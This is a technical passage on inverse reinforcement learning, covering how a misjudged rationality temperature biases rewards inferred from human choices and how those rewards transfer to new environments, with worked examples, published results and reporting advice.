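In a soft sequential model, too low a β̂ also inflates the entropy bonus. Suppose someone can take a coffee, worth 1, or enter a room with four identical rolls and take one. At other times, they choose between a coffee and a bag of two rolls. The first choice occurs twice as often as the second. A roll is really worth 0.7, the true temperature is 0.05, and the analyst is deciding whether a roll is worth 0.7 or 0.3.

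This person takes the coffee over the room 99% of the time and almost always takes the bag over the coffee. Choosing the bag is clear evidence that a roll is worth 0.7, since two rolls at 0.3 would be worth less than a coffee. But at α̂ = 1, the soft model adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the value of the room. It predicts that the person will take the coffee only 25% of the time if a roll is worth 0.7, and 33% if it is worth 0.3. Both predictions are far too low, but the one for 0.3 is closer. After 90 choices, the evidence favours 0.3, the wrong value, by more than 100 to 1 on average.

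Inference selects the wrong value whenever α̂ is above about 0.36. The Boltzmann model on optimal values, which has no bonus, would give the correct value from the same data at any α̂. The error therefore comes from the bonus, and assuming a high temperature for safety would cause it.

Known payments can also make underestimating rationality the worse mistake. In the two-route example, the error is unbounded only when α̂ is too high. In the trajectory model, however, too low an α̂ adds optimism about chance, which is another reason not to overestimate rationality there.

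The simulated demonstrations in the gridworld tests were also sequential, and underestimating β increased regret only slightly. This is limited reassurance about soft models in general, because every tile offered the same moves, so no route had many more options per step than another. The printed formula also gives entropy a fixed weight, so lowering β̂ doesn't increase the entropy bonus.

When the candidates have a fixed scale, it is better to estimate β̂ together with the reward than to bias it in either direction. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option, which averages over the unknown reward and needs no calibration. In both the toll and coffee examples, joint estimation would give a high β̂ and the right ranking. If the data are too sparse for that, the analyst can fit the model at several plausible temperatures and report only the conclusions that hold at all of them.

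### What a fitted temperature can repair

The people in the examples so far have made random mistakes or none, but real people also make systematic ones. Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds by changing one part of the ordinary Bellman recursion at a time.

| Bias | Change to the recursion |
|---|---|
| Noise | Uses the averaged backup instead of the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Raises transition probabilities to a power n and rescales them, so that likely outcomes seem more certain when n is above 1 |
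| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales |
| Prospect bias | Replaces each reward by the logarithm of 1 plus its size, with a separate weight on losses |
| Extremal | Values the most intense moment instead of the sum of rewards |
| Myopia | Uses a lower discount factor, or looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the distant future less |

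They ran these agents in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate rewards. They computed the exact posterior probability of each candidate from up to 30 observed steps, then measured the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. If all 64 candidates are equally likely beforehand, making no inference gives a loss of ln 64, or about 4.16.

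Treating a biased agent as merely noisy could give a higher loss than keeping the prior unchanged. In one grid, for example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one is beyond its planning horizon. Under the noisy model, this choice implies that the distant reward can't be much larger.

Chan and colleagues fixed β̂ at 10 for the noisy model throughout this comparison rather than fitting it, so the result combines the wrong kind of error with a temperature that may have been far too low. A higher temperature would have limited the damage, since at β̂ = 0 the posterior is just the prior.

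Raising the temperature would have slowed the accumulation of misleading evidence but not reversed it. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1, and the agent always takes it because it overlooks a distant reward worth 4. The analyst considers 4 and 0.5 as possible values for the distant reward and ignores discounting. At an assumed temperature of α̂ = 1, each choice favours 0.5 by 13 to 1. At α̂ = 10, each choice favours 0.5 by only 1.2 to 1, but ten choices together still favour it by more than 6 to 1.

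#### Biases that a fitted β̂ can and can't absorb

Ghosal and colleagues did fit β̂ to biased agents, which made softmax choices with β = 1 from biased values. The default β̂ of 1 therefore had the right amount of random noise but ignored the bias. Fitting still reduced regret for short-sighted agents and for agents whose values depended on the most intense moment. For agents with both biases, regret (± standard error) was 0.37 ± 0.12 with the default, 0.11 ± 0.08 with the fitted value and 0.05 ± 0.10 with the true model of the bias. The improvement from fitting is large but not conclusive, at about 1.8 standard errors if the runs were independent. For short-sighted agents, lowering the default to 0.5 narrowed the gap in regret between the default and the fitted value, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

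Fitting β̂ didn't help with optimists. The best value for the same optimist varied widely between rewards, so one calibrated on known rewards didn't carry over to an unknown reward. That makes sense, because optimism affects choices only when outcomes are uncertain. For very strong optimism or pessimism, no candidate reward came close to reproducing the behaviour at any β̂ tested.

A stable β̂ and a good fit aren't enough to ensure accurate reward inference either. When agents planned with a discount factor of 0.1, β̂ hardly varied between rewards and the noisy model reproduced their behaviour well. But other candidate rewards fitted that behaviour about as well as the true reward did, so the fitted model was still worse at inferring the reward than the true model of the bias.

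A theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) helps to explain this. It bounds the expected squared error in the reward by 2/k times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the model's. Here k measures how sharply the log-likelihood of each action curves as the reward changes. Fitting β̂ can reduce the divergence, but if behaviour barely depends on the reward, k is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Lowering β̂ also lowers k, because the model's choices then depend less on the reward.

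The guarantee also requires k to be positive for every action. Hong and colleagues prove that, without this condition, a tiny difference in behaviour can cause a huge error in the reward. They prove this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, and such a change is unlikely to happen by accident. In experiments with a moon-landing game, they combined ten people's demonstrations into one policy and moved the model gradually from near-optimal behaviour towards this policy. The reward error fell steadily, with no sudden jumps.

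#### Noise as a source of information

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased agent can reveal more about its reward than a rational one if the analyst models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, and the log loss of the inferred reward was 1.383, barely below the prior's 1.386. The log loss was 0.690 for drivers who planned only three steps ahead.

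Random noise can also make choices more informative about rewards. Someone who always takes the better option reveals only which option is better, while a softmax agent also reveals how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove this with a choice between a reward of 0 and one that may be 1, 2, 3 or more. The optimal agent behaves the same way in every case, but the softmax agent's choice probabilities identify the reward exactly, provided the analyst knows β.

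#### Calibrating for recovery

An analyst with several known rewards can choose β̂ by how well it recovers them, instead of how well it predicts behaviour. For each candidate β̂, the analyst infers each known reward as if it were unknown and computes the log loss on the true reward. Since the candidates include β̂ = 0, which leaves the prior unchanged, the best value can't do worse than the prior on these rewards. It can still do worse on a new reward, so the calibration tasks should include the kinds of delay and risk found in the real task.

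If the best β̂ is close to zero, the noisy model reveals little about that person's reward, and it is better to model the bias. The model of the bias may not need to be very precise. In many of the random environments, Chan and colleagues' inference beat the noisy model even when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Confusing a short planning horizon with a low discount factor also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

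## Reusing the inferred reward at another temperature or in another environment

People infer rewards to use them for other tasks, such as training a machine or predicting how drivers would respond to a closed road. Whether a wrong temperature matters depends on what changes between the fit and the new use. Ordinary planning in the original environment is the least risky use, and planning under new dynamics is the riskiest.

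### Planning in the original environment

An ordinary planner whose reward has the wrong scale still finds the best policy.

This is no longer true once a new reward is added in different units. Suppose the direct route and the junction are worth 1 and 0.5, and an analyst who assumed twice the true temperature has inferred 2 and 1. The city then introduces a toll that lowers the reward of the direct route by 0.6. The direct route is now worth 0.4, so the junction is better. But a planner that subtracts the toll from the inferred reward compares 1.4 with 1 and chooses the direct route. To correct this, the analyst would have to double the toll as well.

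A soft planner that uses the fitted temperature α̂ reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, including mistakes, so it can predict that behaviour but not improve on it.

An engineer who wants a more careful agent can lower the temperature to some new value α′. By the scaling identity, planning with the reward c·r at temperature α′ gives the same policy as planning with the true reward r at temperature α′/c. At the junction with four equal options, α′ = 0.2 gives these results:

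| Scale factor c | Temperature the agent behaves as if it had | P(direct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

If the demonstrator's temperature was overestimated by a factor of two, the new agent is much more decisive than the engineer intended. If the temperature was underestimated by the same factor, the agent slightly prefers the junction, although it should clearly prefer the direct route at the temperature the engineer chose.

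The engineer can avoid this error by choosing α′ as a fraction of α̂. Setting α′ to half of α̂ produces an agent half as noisy as the demonstrator, whatever c is. If the demonstrator's true temperature was 0.4 and the analyst assumed 0.8, α′ should be 0.4, and the agent goes direct 75% of the time.

### Taking options away

Closing a road or withdrawing a treatment removes actions but doesn't change the effects of the others. Potential shaping is still harmless, because it adds the same φ(s) to the value of every remaining action. Any reward that fits the old behaviour therefore predicts the same new behaviour, provided the soft backup is the right model.

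van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this to predict how a soft agent would respond to a smaller set of actions, possibly at a different temperature. They set the demonstrator's temperature to 1, so a new temperature of 0.5 describes an agent half as noisy as the demonstrator. As the reward they use log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. They prove that it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, in units of the demonstrator's temperature, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

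They also derive confidence intervals for these differences. The intervals are valid in large samples if the soft model is right, the discount factor is known, every action's probability is above some minimum, and the estimates of behaviour and values converge fast enough. In a simulation with four actions and 10,000 trajectories, their correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a new soft policy from 0.064 to 0.009. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% of 300 repetitions, compared with 90% with only 2,500 trajectories.

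#### Doctor visits and sterilisation

van der Laan and colleagues applied the method to a 1987 survey of medical care, with data on 731 episodes of acute illness. Every day, each employed person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The team estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor during the first three days of an illness. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted number of visits fell by 0.225 per episode, and the policy's value rose by 0.379 (95% interval 0.285 to 0.473).

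People appear to gain from losing access to a doctor because this value counts only the inferred reward and leaves out the entropy bonus. The same thing happens in the choice between rewards of 1 and 0.5 at a temperature of 0.5. Removing the worse option raises the expected reward from 0.866 to 1 but lowers the soft value from 1.157 to 1. If the noise comes from payoffs the analyst can't see, such as a symptom that makes a visit worthwhile, the soft value is the better measure of welfare, and removing an option can never raise it. If the noise is error, people may be better off without the option. The choices are the same in both cases, so the data can't show whether the restriction helps.

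The team also removed sterilisation from the options of 2,104 couples in a contraception survey. Predicted discounted births barely changed, because most couples who would have chosen sterilisation switched to temporary contraception.

Predicted numbers of visits and births don't depend on the units of reward, so assuming the wrong temperature can't affect them here. But converting the gain of 0.379 to dollars requires multiplying it by the temperature in dollars. If the temperature is known only to within a factor of two, so is the gain in dollars, even if the confidence interval is narrow, because the interval covers only sampling error.

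### Changing where an action leads

A pure scale error is harmless even when the dynamics change. In every environment, the reward c·r ranks policies in the same order as r, and a soft planner using c·r and α̂ behaves as the demonstrator would. But many fits return c·r plus some shaping, and shaping that is harmless under the old dynamics can change which policies the reward favors under new ones.

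Suppose a person in state u can stop or move. Stopping has a known reward of 1 and ends the process. Moving has a true reward of 0 and leads to state x, where the only action has a known reward of 4 and ends the process. There is no discounting, and the person's temperature is 1. The log-odds of moving are 0 + 4 − 1 = 3, so the person moves 95% of the time.

If an analyst assumes a temperature of 2, moving must have a total advantage of 6 to produce the same log-odds. The fixed payments of 1 and 4 account for 3 of that, so the analyst infers a reward of 3 for moving itself and fits the choices perfectly.

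Later, moving leads to y. Stopping is then better under the true reward, where it is worth 1 and moving is worth 0, but moving is better under the inferred reward, where it is worth 3 and stopping is worth 1. With soft planning, the person would now move 27% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 73%.

This happens because the wrong temperature doubled the advantage of moving, from 3 to 6, but did not double the payment at x. Losing x takes away 4 in both cases, which is enough to reverse an advantage of 3 but not one of 6.

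The anchor formula derived earlier gives the size of this error in general. The fitted reward is c·r plus shaping with a function W, which is (1 − c) times the value of always taking the anchored action. The shaping subtracts the expected W under the old dynamics. When the dynamics change, the planner therefore acts as if the reward were

c·r(s,a) + γ × (expected W under the new dynamics − expected W under the old).

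In the example, W is −4 at x and 0 at y, so moving gets a false bonus of 4. On the doubled scale, stopping is worth 2, so moving beats stopping by 2.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar error. If the planner uses γ′ instead of γ, the false term is (γ′ − γ) times the expected W at the next state. With the original destination x and γ′ = 0.2, moving is worth 0.8 under the true reward and stopping is better, but the inferred reward gives moving a value of 3.8.

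#### Wrong anchors do the same damage

Fixing the anchor rewards at zero avoids this error, but only if their true values are zero. Suppose the analyst assumes the correct temperature of 1 but sets the rewards for stopping and for the action at x to zero by convention. The inferred reward for moving is again 3, and the planner again moves to y.

Using log π as the reward has the same effect. It gives −0.05 for moving and −3.05 for stopping, so the planner moves even if moving leads nowhere useful. This reward can be reused safely when options are removed, but not when a change in the environment alters where they lead.

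#### Watching people in both environments

If the analyst can observe people after the change, they can also calculate the temperature from the known payments. Replacing x with y lowers the value of moving by 4 and the log-odds of moving from 3 to −1, also a drop of 4, so the temperature is 1. This calculation doesn't require knowing the reward for moving, but it assumes that the people and their temperature are the same in both environments. Cao and colleagues showed more generally that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity in an inferred reward.

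### What the theorems rule out

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that behaviour in one environment can't guarantee a useful reward in another with different transitions, even if the temperature and the rest of the model are right. The theorem covers rewards that may depend on the next state, and models whose predictions stay the same when reward moves between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. The soft backup and the Boltzmann model on optimal values both have this property. However small the change in transitions, the rewards that fit any observed behaviour include pairs that are as far apart as possible under the new transitions, with a distance of 1 on a scale where 0 means the same ordering of policies.

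The paper illustrates this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability 1/3, and the other three directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. Another could give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so they produce the same behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, only straight steps remain, and the agent would favour going right under the first reward and left under the second.

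Restricting the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out this pair but still allows shaping by the expected φ at the next state, which misleads the planner in the stop-or-move example.

A parallel theorem covers a change of discount factor. Suppose an agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Adding γX to the reward for the step into s₁ and subtracting X from the reward for the next step changes nothing at the original discount factor γ. At a new discount factor γ′, the route through s₁ gains (γ − γ′)X. If the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.94 and X is 1,000, the gain is 10, which could outweigh all the other rewards.

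These are worst cases, and few people would propose a reward with an offsetting 1,000 in it. According to the paper, limits on the reward can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, two rewards that are each nonzero on only one transition cannot differ by shaping. Such a limit helps only if the true reward also satisfies it.

The theorems suggest that a good fit isn't evidence that the reward will transfer. That evidence has to come from anchors, justified limits on the reward, or behaviour in more than one environment.

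### Transferring an anchored reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that with one anchor per state, exactly one reward fits the behaviour. If the anchors and the temperature are right and the agent follows the soft backup, that reward is the true one, and it can be used under any dynamics.

Hao and colleagues study what happens when an analyst uses an anchored reward to plan in a target environment with different transitions, discounting and temperature. The usual approach infers the reward first and then plans with it, so any error left over from solving the first environment's equations carries over into the reward used for planning. Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of that error but doesn't remove errors in the estimated transitions.

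Both methods have proven error bounds, which assume that the demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal at a known temperature, that the candidate functions include the true values, and that the data cover the states and actions the new policy will need. The bound on regret, the reward lost by using the estimated policy, is proportional to the error in the values divided by the target temperature, so the same error can lose more reward when the target temperature is lower and the agent is more decisive.

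#### The sepsis simulator

The team tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The discount factor was 0.95 in the original environment and 0.975 in the target, and the transition probabilities differed slightly. The table shows results with 2,500 demonstration episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The value error is the mean squared error over states.

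| Target temperature | Value error, separate steps | Value error, coupled | Regret, separate steps | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The coupled method reduced the value error by about 90% but hardly changed the regret. It is therefore much better for estimating how well a policy will do, but only slightly better for choosing one. The target-side advantage persisted when the change in transitions was about six times as large.

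The experiment gives little evidence about the effect of a wrong temperature. Hao and colleagues computed the "true" reward for the evaluation from the demonstrator's policy with the temperature set to 1, using the same anchors as the methods. If 1 was the wrong temperature, the benchmark would contain the same mistake as the estimates. They acknowledge that misjudging the demonstrator's temperature may harm both the inferred reward and performance in the target environment, and leave the problem to future work.

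Their results do show how sensitive the final policy can be to the target temperature. The best soft policy gives its most likely action an average probability of 84% at a target temperature of 0.05 and 56% at 0.2. Since these temperatures are relative to the demonstrator's, misjudging the demonstrator's temperature by a factor of four could make that much difference even if the anchors were scaled correctly.

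The choice of anchor action also affects accuracy. Two versions of the coupled method had the same average error in their value estimates for the original environment, but their reward errors were 18.6 and 4.8. The less accurate version had a much larger error for the no-treatment action, and because that action was the anchor, its error affected every other reward. Anchoring an action that appears often in the data is safer.

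### What to report with an inferred reward

To tell which of these uses are safe, someone who receives a table of rewards also needs to know how the analyst obtained the rewards and how much the conclusions depend on the temperature.

When the reward can take any value and each state has one anchor, inferring rewards at a range of temperatures takes little computation. The analyst estimates the choice probabilities once, then uses a linear equation with α̂ log π as its input to get the anchored reward for each α̂. Every inferred reward therefore changes along a straight line as α̂ changes, and results at two temperatures are enough to determine that line. If the reward is restricted or has a prior, the analyst has to refit the model at each temperature.

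In the stop-or-move example, the inferred reward for moving is 3α̂ − 3. If calibration puts the person's temperature between 0.8 and 1.2, this reward is between −0.6 and 0.6. If moving leads to y, stopping is the better choice throughout this range, and the recommendation would change only at a temperature of about 1.33. This threshold is more useful to report than the single best estimate of the reward, which is 0, because it shows how wrong the temperature would have to be to change the recommendation.

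van der Laan and colleagues report their results at three discount factors, which is a good model for reporting temperatures too. In the illness data, the estimated gain from restricting doctor visits barely changed, from 0.383 at a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.409 at 0.99. But the inferred reward for staying home without seeing a doctor, measured at the start of an illness and relative to working, rose from 0.18 to 0.86. At 0.90 its confidence interval included zero, and at 0.99 it didn't. A reader can rely on the first result without knowing people's true discount factor, but not on the second.

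The following table lists what to report, with the stop-or-move example filled in.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion | The equation for V and the treatment of chance | Soft backup; transitions are certain |
| Temperature | α̂ and how the analyst chose it | 1, from calibration; plausible range 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Anchors | Which rewards are fixed, in what units, and on what evidence | Stopping pays 1 and the action at x pays 4, both known payments |
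| Discount and dynamics | γ and the transitions used in the fit | No discounting; moving leads to x |
| Horizon | Number of steps, length of a step, and value of the final state | At most two steps; final value 0 |
| Action set | The actions in each state, with any duplicates merged | Stop or move at u; one action at x |
| Sensitivity range | Conclusions across plausible temperatures, and where they change | Reward for moving is −0.6 to 0.6; if moving leads to y, stop unless the temperature exceeds 1.33 |

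The horizon and action set belong on the list because the entropy bonus depends on both.
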